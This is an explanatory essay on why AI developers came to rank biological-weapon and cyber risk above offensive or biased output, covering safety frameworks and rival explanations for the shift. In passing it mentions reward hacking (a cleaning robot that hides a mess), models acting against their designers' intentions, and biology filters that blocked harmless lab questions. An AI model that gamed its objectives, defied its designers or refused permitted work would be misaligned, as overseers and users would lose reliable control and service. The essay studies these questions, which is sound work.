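# Why AI developers turned to bioweapon and cyber risk: existential-risk influence, regulatory strategy and rising capability

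## What changed in how AI developers ranked harms, and when?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write rules on what assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude may help with. Between about 2022 and 2024, they changed which harms came first in those rules. Their earlier safety work dealt mostly with offensive or biased output and disinformation. By May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a policy that made the handling of new models depend on tests of whether they could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

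People disagree about why AI developers turned to bioweapon and cyber risk. Some credit founders, staff and funders who feared that AI could cause human extinction. Others see a commercial strategy to focus regulators on speculative disasters rather than on lawsuits over harm that AI products already do. A simpler explanation is that the models improved until they could help with tasks that older models could not. All three explanations depend on what the companies changed and in what order, so this section covers that first.

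### Offensive content and dangerous content

A company's harm policy sets out which requests its assistant should answer, answer only in part, or refuse. The company enforces the policy by training the model to decline, running separate programs that screen questions and answers, and closing the accounts of people who keep making requests the model should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model and what safeguards it added, describes such a combination for biology.

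Offensive content does harm through its words, so anyone can judge a limerick about how stupid the people in the next town are in a few seconds. Dangerous content may look innocent. If a user asks why a culture of baker's yeast has stopped growing, an assistant can explain how to find the fault without offending or harming anyone. The same troubleshooting for a dangerous pathogen could supply a step that a would-be attacker lacked. This harm depends largely on the advice being correct, since wrong advice about growing a pathogen mostly just inconveniences the person who follows it, while an insult hurts whether or not it is true.

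The difference affects how a company has to test, as Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) pointed out early on. Its biosecurity experts advised that a person often has to string together many accurate pieces of information to do harm, so one "harmful-sounding output" proves little. A company therefore needs specialists to judge whether a chain of laboratory advice would work, rather than the ordinary readers who can grade insults.

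This shift also affects what the filters catch by mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced looser screening for the Claude Fable 5 model, which had been handing some biology conversations over to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the looser screening reduced these handovers by about 85%. The company expected users to notice the difference on questions such as how to read a lab result, which are inoffensive but had been caught because they concerned biology.

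### Priorities from 2020 to 2022

In documents from the start of the decade, AI companies put offence, bias and deception near the top of the harms they discussed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the GPT-3 model, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI began their discussion of wider effects with misuse, such as misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays. They then measured bias by gender, race and religion. For 83% of the 388 occupations they tested, GPT-3 was more likely to follow the occupation with a word for a man than with a word for a woman.

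Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind drew up a fuller list in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They sorted 21 risks into six areas, starting with discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (abusive or hateful language). The list also included help with writing code for cyberattacks or weapons, so the idea was not new in 2023. But it was far down the list, as one entry under malicious uses, the fourth area.

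In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks, to provoke the company's models, and collected 38,961 attempts. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical advice. Crowdworkers were a sensible choice for that job, though they could not have judged answers about virology.

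### From the GPT-4 system card to the Frontier Safety Framework

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and included a system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card covers twelve safety challenges, starting with hallucination (confident falsehood), harmful content, unfair treatment of social groups and disinformation. The proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons is fifth, and cybersecurity is seventh. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 still produced biased and unreliable content, as earlier models had, and that its greater coherence could make false content more persuasive. The card described tests and fixes but did not commit OpenAI to any action if a later model did worse.

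The first promises came on July 21, 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external security testing before release, against risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity", in the words that Anthropic quoted five days later. The commitments included no passing standard for the tests and no penalties. The older concerns were still present, as the companies also promised research on bias, discrimination and privacy. Bias and discrimination were also among the subjects for testing, but they came at the end of a list that began with biological, chemical and radiological risks and cyber capabilities.

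Anthropic's own report followed on July 26. Over six months, the company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who questioned a model through a private interface without the monitoring used on the public version. The experts found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas, and saw signs that larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology, compared with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small for the moment but growing fast, and expected real danger within two or three years. Outsiders could not check these findings because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive. The company also had not yet measured models against a search engine, which it listed among the experiments still to do.

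Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as internet search. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift, because people can already read the textbook. Measured uplift depends on the baseline, and companies have not agreed on a common one. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's later trials, which compared people who had Claude with people who had only basic internet resources. OpenAI's current policy uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline like these, a new model can count as dangerous even if it adds little to the models already on sale.

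In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Such a framework commits a company to specific safeguards if tests show that its models have dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation that runs such tests, had proposed the idea earlier that year. The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic described as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic considered two sources of catastrophe: deliberate misuse, such as using a model to make bioweapons, and a model acting on its own against its designers' intentions. It graded models by AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. If a model reached a level for which the company lacked adequate safeguards, Anthropic committed to withholding its release and, if necessary, pausing training.

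OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued as a trial version in December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). OpenAI would score each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. It would release a model only if its scores were medium or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical. OpenAI later wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had published the framework well before its models came near capabilities at this level. Any explanation of the change therefore has to account for OpenAI writing these rules in anticipation of such capabilities.

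Google DeepMind followed Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and the automation of machine-learning research. For each, the framework described "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind committed to testing models often enough to detect when they were approaching these levels. Its commitments were looser than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, and it would decide later how to respond to a particular model.

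The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies joined the pledge and that twelve had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies state conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

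The thresholds have also become more exact. In the current version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, the lower threshold concerns people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree, and the upper one concerns the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

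### What the companies kept

Developers also kept the older categories of harm. OpenAI still tests for hateful content, self-harm and violence, and has added subjects that received little attention in 2020. For users under 18, the GPT-6 Astra card reports separate results on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Anthropic runs standard tests on its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

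The change in how developers ranked harms shows most clearly in their frameworks. In METR's table of the threats that each of the twelve policies covers, eleven list biological or CBRN weapons. Only two, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, list unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's is also the only one that lists no biological threat. This is partly a matter of definition, since a policy on catastrophe will naturally leave out insults, and a company can deal with bias elsewhere. But companies used the frameworks to set out what would make them hold back a model, and most included no present harm. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, the category closest to the old worry about disinformation. OpenAI dropped it in the 2025 revision and left it to its ordinary usage rules, though Google DeepMind has since added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

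Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that the prominence of biological risk in every frontier laboratory's framework was "not necessarily intuitive", since general-purpose models do not specialise in biology. It classed the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and ranked it so high for two main reasons. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to get, which leaves knowledge as more of the remaining barrier. This ranking is based on the size of the worst case, and one based on documented injuries would be different.

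The two groups of tests also differ in what follows a bad result. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. It noted that safety instructions improved the model's behaviour in its consumer app, and released the model. That same month, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The rating meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework then required safeguards even for use by its own staff. The company encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and paused any internal work that did not yet comply. The two results were not equally serious, but only the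 cyber result triggered duties that the company had set in advance.

### Late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capability. It also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a publicly released model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), follows the card's order, with the assessment of these hazards in section 2, directly after the overview, and everyday safety and behaviour in section 3. The order alone is weak evidence of how OpenAI ranks harms, because its September card put everyday safety in section 4 and the hazard assessment in section 10. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's card for its November models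 covers biological threats in section 2, cyber in section 3 and harmful requests in general in section 4.

The effort OpenAI put into its biology tests is better evidence of how it ranks harms. Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places them on pages 7 to 22 of the card. For one test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. An outside firm had the model run several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. Two specialists in pandemic science tested whether vague questions would draw ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards, and judged the model weak at this. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had convened 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other specialists for two days to prepare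 for a model that might reach Critical in biology. By contrast, Anthropic's red team in 2022 consisted of crowdworkers.

Biology and cyber risks now also determine who can use which models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model sold under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work must apply to use Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic vets them before giving them access.

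## What do the rival explanations claim, and what evidence could separate them?

The companies made their first promises in the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and legislators in Europe and the United States were discussing rules for AI. That timing is consistent with the influence of safety-minded staff, with lobbying and with improved models, so the dates alone cannot settle why the companies changed. To test these explanations, we first have to state each one specifically enough that evidence could contradict it.

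In this section, "catastrophic hazards" means harms on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic damage, mainly from biological weapons and cyberattacks. "Present harms" means harms that AI products already cause, such as discrimination, copyright infringement, misinformation and injury to vulnerable users.

### The three accounts

The influence account traces the new priority to particular people:

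1. Before any model could help much with a weapon, some founders, senior staff and funders of the leading developers believed that AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
2. Their jobs or their money let them shape what the companies tested for and what would hold back a release.
3. They settled on biological weapons and cyberattacks as the nearest measurable steps toward the disasters they feared.
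4. Without them, developers with the same models and the same regulators would have ranked these hazards lower, or would have reached them later.

People who accept these claims can still disagree about whether the influence was welcome. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints of researchers who work on present harms. They see the community concerned with existential risk as better coordinated, good at recruiting students, and effective at getting sympathisers into influential positions. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) goes further and treats many of the community's beliefs as religious, so that outsiders need not accept them as dispassionate expertise. A member of that community could accept all four claims and still say the worry was justified, because whether the belief influenced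 the companies is a separate question from whether it was true.

The strategy account starts from what the companies stood to lose:

1. By 2023, they faced the prospect of costly rules and lawsuits over present harms.
2. Talk of catastrophe could lower those costs. It could draw lawmakers toward future dangers, and toward rules that the developers would help to write or that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.
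3. Executives saw this benefit, or at least kept doing what brought it.
4. Without the benefit, they would have given catastrophic hazards less prominence.

The third claim leaves open how much executives planned. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that executives began to warn of losing control of AI just as politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and negotiating the European Union's AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it.

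Industries under threat of regulation usually play danger down, which is awkward for this account. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) describes the normal pattern as denying risks and delaying action, with tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. Kayser-Bril accepts this, notes that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe, and calls the AI companies' approach radically new. But if self-interest can produce both denial and alarm, anyone who holds this account has to explain why alarm served companies better in this industry. The second claim offers an explanation, but it also has to allow for technology companies that took the traditional line. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) quotes a Big Tech executive who opposed regulation based on "imaginary scenarios".

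On the capability account, neither beliefs nor lobbying made much difference:

1. The models of 2020 to 2022 gave an attacker little that a search engine could not, so developers had little reason to put weapons first.
2. Later models gave more, or improved so steadily that their developers could see the danger coming.
3. Any competent developer would then have built similar tests and safeguards at about the same time, whoever worked there and whatever legislators were doing.

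OpenAI wrote its first framework in anticipation of danger, so the capability explanation can account for it only if companies also respond to steady improvement, not just to demonstrated danger. That version is harder to distinguish from the influence explanation, because somebody had to decide that a trend on a graph deserved binding rules. Much of the dispute between the two is about how far ahead of the evidence a company acted, and whether a developer without staff worried about existential risk would have acted as early.

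The rival explanations differ on what the same companies would have done without staff who worried about existential risk, without any prospect of regulation, or with models that stopped improving in 2021. Nobody can run these experiments. The nearest substitutes are companies that had similar models but different people, and periods when political pressure changed while the models kept improving.

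### Origin, survival, motive and effect

Arguments about the three accounts often confuse four questions: why the priority arose, why it lasted, what motivated the individuals involved, and what effect it had. The answers can differ. A founder may introduce a policy out of fear, and the legal department may later defend it for other reasons. A company may adopt a safeguard for publicity, then keep it because a later model is capable enough to make it necessary. In that case the strategy account would explain why the company adopted the safeguard, and the capability account would explain why it kept it.

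People most often confuse motive with effect. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that safety evaluations can steer regulators toward voluntary standards and industry self-governance. They do not argue that the evaluations fail to protect anyone. Because whether a practice is a pretext can depend on its makers' intentions, they examine its effect on the law instead. One of their examples is a 2024 comment on a California bill by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who cited the immaturity of AI testing as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Amodei may have been honest and correct about the science, but his remark was still an argument for relying on the companies' own tests for longer.

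Regulatory capture, the usual charge against the companies, does not depend on motive either. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Capture could therefore occur even if a company's executives were sincere, and a law that suited a company would not show that anyone there had planned it.

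### How a sincere belief can serve an interest

The economist Bruce Yandle developed the best-known model of this overlap while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also want them because their legal competitors have to close one day a week. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

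In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, since neither a moral case nor campaign money can sustain it alone. He also noticed that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They gain from a ban on Sunday sales but would lose from a ban on Sunday drinking, though a Baptist might welcome either.

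No one in such an alliance has to pretend. In the early 1990s, US courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. It had hired wildlife biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own. The conservationists who celebrated were sincere, and they got the protected forest they wanted for the owls.

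In stories of bootleggers and Baptists, the moralist and the profiteer are different people, but with AI they may be the same person. *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (Yandle, 2024) applied the model to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI systems. Yandle wrote in Reason magazine that the appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" Yet a licensing system could also give OpenAI a first-mover advantage and a hand in setting the standards for everyone else. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, likewise says that alliances of bootleggers and Baptists "need not be cynical".

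A modified form of the strategy account would hold even if everyone involved were sincere. A company can promote people whose honest convictions suit its position, and its investors can tolerate a safety policy that looks expensive because it pleases regulators. Equally, a company that profits from a warning may still believe it, as a sprinkler manufacturer may believe its own warnings about fire. Finding out whether conviction or profit drives a company's decisions requires cases where the two would lead it to act differently.

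### Six tests

The table sets out what a holder of each account should expect to find.

| Test | Influence account | Strategy account | Capability account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern comes before both dangerous models and proposed rules | Warnings grow when rules or lawsuits over present harms come close | Safeguards follow test results or a measured trend |
| Differences between companies | Companies with more safety-focused founders and staff move first and go further | Companies with most to lose from rules on present harms stress catastrophe most | Companies with equally capable models act alike |
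| Costs borne | Companies accept delays and lost sales that bring no political benefit | Companies prefer cheap promises, or costs that weigh more on rivals | Costs rise and fall with the danger that tests show |
| Positions on actual bills | Companies back binding rules on catastrophe even at some cost to themselves | Companies back regulation in general but resist enforceable duties and liability, or favour terms that burden rivals | Companies favour rules tied to tested capability; little else follows |
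| Response when regulatory pressure falls | Safeguards stay while the people who wanted them stay in charge | Warnings fade and expensive safeguards shrink | Safeguards stay, and grow as models improve |
| Internal documents | Staff worry about catastrophe in private as they do in public | Staff discuss the legal or political value of the message | Test results set off the decisions |

Timing is the weakest of the six kinds of evidence for 2023, when public alarm, better models and proposed laws all arrived together. Documents from before ChatGPT are more useful, since neither a dangerous model nor an imminent law can explain them. Comparisons between companies are weak for a different reason, which is that developers copy each other. After sixteen of them signed the same pledge in Seoul, similar policies at two companies could reflect imitation as easily as similar models.

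The costs a developer accepts are harder to interpret when they can also improve its reputation. A delayed release that makes headlines may please regulators and customers enough to make up for the lost revenue. Costs that few outsiders notice would be better evidence, such as the cost of computing power used to screen conversations, or sales lost because filters block biologists' harmless questions.

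Actual bills are a sharper test of the strategy account if its proponents say beforehand what they expect. Most public discussion of regulatory capture assumes that large companies want strict rules to keep out newcomers. When Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, most worried instead that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. If support for a bill counts as an attempt to block rivals and opposition counts as an attempt to avoid duties, any response will seem to confirm the account. Yandle's point about details helps avoid this problem, because a bill's exemptions, thresholds and liability clauses show who would bear its costs.

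Industry opposition to regulation is also ambiguous as evidence in another way. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts the industry's earlier cooperation with government on safety with its resistance to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and review from the largest developers. This contrast counts against the influence account only to the extent that people who fear catastrophe had no other reason to oppose the bill, and some of them might have thought it was badly drafted.

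A drop in regulatory pressure is the closest thing to an experiment that could separate these explanations. Susan Dudley, an economist who worked on regulation under several US administrations, found in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the moral arguments that succeed can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. If companies warn of catastrophe mainly for advantage, they should change their argument when a new government cares about something else, such as competition with China. The test is imperfect because pressure seldom falls everywhere at once. A company under less pressure from the federal government may still face regulation in California or the EU, or lawsuits.

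Internal documents could reveal reasons that companies don't give publicly. But these documents mostly become public through lawsuits and leaks, and litigants and leakers select what supports their case. Even if an executive wrote in a memo that safety work helps the company in Washington, that would not show that the company did the work for that reason.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

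Political scientists have a method for this kind of problem, in which they weigh rival explanations of a single historical event. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, base it on Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. For two rival accounts, A and B, it reads:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

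The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable under both accounts has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't favor either one, however striking it is.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives even odds to the influence and strategy accounts, then hears a chief executive warn that AI could help terrorists make a pandemic virus. An executive would very probably give that warning whether frightened or calculating. If the warning is 90% likely under both accounts, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the odds stay even.

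Fairfield and Charman's rule for such statements is that when a source has motives, the evidence is the fact that the source said something, and whether it is true remains open. In their hypothetical example, a president's adviser tells an interviewer that a pension reform passed because the president appealed to the public. The adviser might say the same thing if the president's chief of staff had bribed the legislature.

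Suppose that regulatory pressure falls and the company keeps an expensive safeguard anyway. Say this is 80% likely under the influence account and 40% likely under the strategy account. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, so someone who started at even odds would now favour influence by 2 to 1. If these were the only two possible explanations, that person's probability for the influence account would rise from 50% to about 67%. A more suspicious person who started at 4 to 1 in favour of strategy would apply the same ratio and still favour strategy, but only by 2 to 1.

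A ratio of 2 is modest evidence. Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the odds comes to about 3 decibels, which in sound is roughly the smallest change in loudness that a listener notices. They suggest about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence, which would take ten separate findings, each as strong as the retained safeguard.

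The findings would also have to be independent of each other under each account. If the company kept its biology safeguard, it probably kept its cyber safeguard too, perhaps because the same policy covers both. Once the biology result is known, the cyber result might be 95% likely under the influence account and 80% likely under the strategy account. It would then raise the odds in favor of the influence account only from 2 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, whereas treating it as independent evidence would raise them to 4 to 1.

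If the capability account is right and better models make the safeguard necessary, a company would keep it whatever the politics, so 80% is a fair figure for this account too. If all three accounts start out equally likely and the company keeps the safeguard, the probabilities become 40% for influence, 40% for capability and 20% for strategy. This evidence weakens the strategy account but doesn't help choose between the other two. Choosing between them would require comparing companies with similar models but different staff.

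Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary in historical work. The numbers are mainly useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who argue over whether Anthropic is sincere may find that they disagree about how likely a self-interested company would be to keep that safeguard, which is a narrower question and easier to investigate.

### When more than one account is true

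The arithmetic so far assumes that exactly one account is correct. Zaks (2017) argues in *Relationships Among Rivals* that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science, and these three are plainly not exclusive. A company could employ people who fear extinction, profit from voicing that fear, and have a model that helps with virology. Adding up evidence as if only one account could be true would count every point for one against the others.

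Bennett, Charman and Fairfield reply in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) that the list of hypotheses has to change, not Bayes' rule, which follows directly from the basic rules of probability. Fairfield and Charman had shown how in 2017, using the example of presidents who might break a campaign promise because they wanted to serve voters, enrich themselves, or both. They divided these motives into five hypotheses, ranging from almost wholly serving voters to almost wholly self-enrichment, with three mixtures in between. Only one of the five can be true, although most of them include both motives.

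Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, makes the same point with a car engine that runs badly. The spark plug and the fuel line may both be partly at fault, which is a different diagnosis from a fault in either alone and calls for a different repair. Bennett notes that it is more useful to specify how the causes worked together than to ask which was most important, though that question can always force explanations apart. For AI developers, one such hypothesis is that worried staff wrote the first policies and improving models then made those policies hard to drop. Another is that commercial advantage decided which of the staff's proposals the company adopted.

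Allowing for mixed causes weakens the conclusion considerably, because evidence can count clearly against strategy as the main cause but only slightly against strategy having played a large part. In an invented example, three hypotheses start out equally likely: the priority came mostly from influence, mostly from strategy, or equally from both. Suppose the safeguard had an 80%, 40% and 70% chance of being retained under each, respectively. Given that it was retained, the probabilities become 42% for "mostly influence", 21% for "mostly strategy" and 37% for the equal mixture. "Mostly influence" is still twice as likely as "mostly strategy", but the probability that strategy played a large part, which is the sum of the last two figures, has only fallen from 67% to 58%.

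The list also has to cover every serious possibility, and nobody can be sure that it does. The three accounts leave out, for example, imitation and demands from government security officials as possible explanations. Bennett points out that adding a new hypothesis takes less work than it seems, because comparing it with just one existing hypothesis on each piece of evidence also establishes how it compares with all the others.

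## Who carried concern about catastrophe into the AI companies?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI put their worries about catastrophe in writing before there was a dangerous model to test or a bill to oppose. This is what we would expect if worried people brought the focus on bioweapon and cyber risk into the companies.

### What the founders feared

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later, in an interview on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The fear dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in an essay, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that machines could come to dominate people as they grew more capable. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al.,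 2026) traces modern AI safety research to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher who started LessWrong.

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI opened, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to appear but less likely to kill everyone. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the writings of AI "doomers" inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

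Some of the OpenAI founders' private emails became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory with safety as "a first-class requirement". By September 2017 the other founders were worried about Musk as well. Ilya Sutskever, writing also for Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's terms would let him become the dictator. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

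Each side in the lawsuit released emails that helped its case, so the emails are not a fair sample. Still, the founders' private worries match Altman's public ones, and they had no product to defend at the time. The emails also show that conviction was mixed with competitive motives early on. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that sharing all of OpenAI's research was the right strategy for the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", and that the company could stop sharing later. OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers. The only thing Altman wrote about lawmakers in his May email was that the laboratory would obey regulation and "aggressively support" it.

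### From "Concrete Problems" to Anthropic

Fear of a superintelligence did not by itself give engineers anything to work on. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley offered them a programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe it as the step that turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

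- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way.
- **Reward hacking:** it scores well by covering up a mess instead of cleaning it.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner cannot afford to check every job.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits learned in an office into a factory, where they are dangerous.

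The paper said that people could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios, and that such scenarios made the discussion speculative. It mentioned misuse, meaning attacks that people might carry out with AI, only in a list of related topics that included privacy and fairness.

Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. A third, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation group became METR.

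Amodei had moved to OpenAI and become its vice-president of research. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 started Anthropic with a group that included Olah, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed at OpenAI that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that scale alone would not make them safe. In a later interview he denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

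Anthropic gave its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It expected AI to matter perhaps as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and wrote that "we aren't confident it will go well". It also argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models. Anthropic is sincere about this as far as anyone can tell, but the argument also justifies building and selling those models, and a group that simply wanted its own AI company would have needed a similar one. The founding of Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it first appears.

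### The critics' version

Some of the sharpest critics of these companies agree that belief in catastrophic risk did much to create the companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that effective altruism was driving the field's research agenda. The essay predates the first frontier safety framework, so she was not inferring that influence from the frameworks in hindsight.

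In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, published a longer argument in the journal First Monday. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, among them transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human biology), effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they set out to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They argue that it grew out of these ideologies, which they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. They also object that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

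In an interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said that profit explains nearly all of a fossil fuel company's motivation. Torres thinks it explains half or less of the motivation at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI, but added that many of their employees reject these beliefs or don't know about them.

Gebru and Torres's account of why people set out to build AGI, even if it is right, doesn't explain why a company ranks one harm above another. Legg was worried about catastrophe in 2011 and Altman in 2015, yet OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020 discussed spam and gender bias, and DeepMind's 2021 list of harms began with discrimination. The founders had been worried for years, so their worry alone cannot explain a change in 2023, and something else must have turned it into company rules.

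### Hiring, research and drafting

Hiring is the easiest part of the route to document. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community from outside, analysing four ways it recruits people and produces ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed told Hendrix that they began in 2022, when an influx of cryptocurrency money seemed likely to give a tightly clustered group much wider reach.

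They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), and ends up building language models at a company. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also highlights the paper's findings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture.

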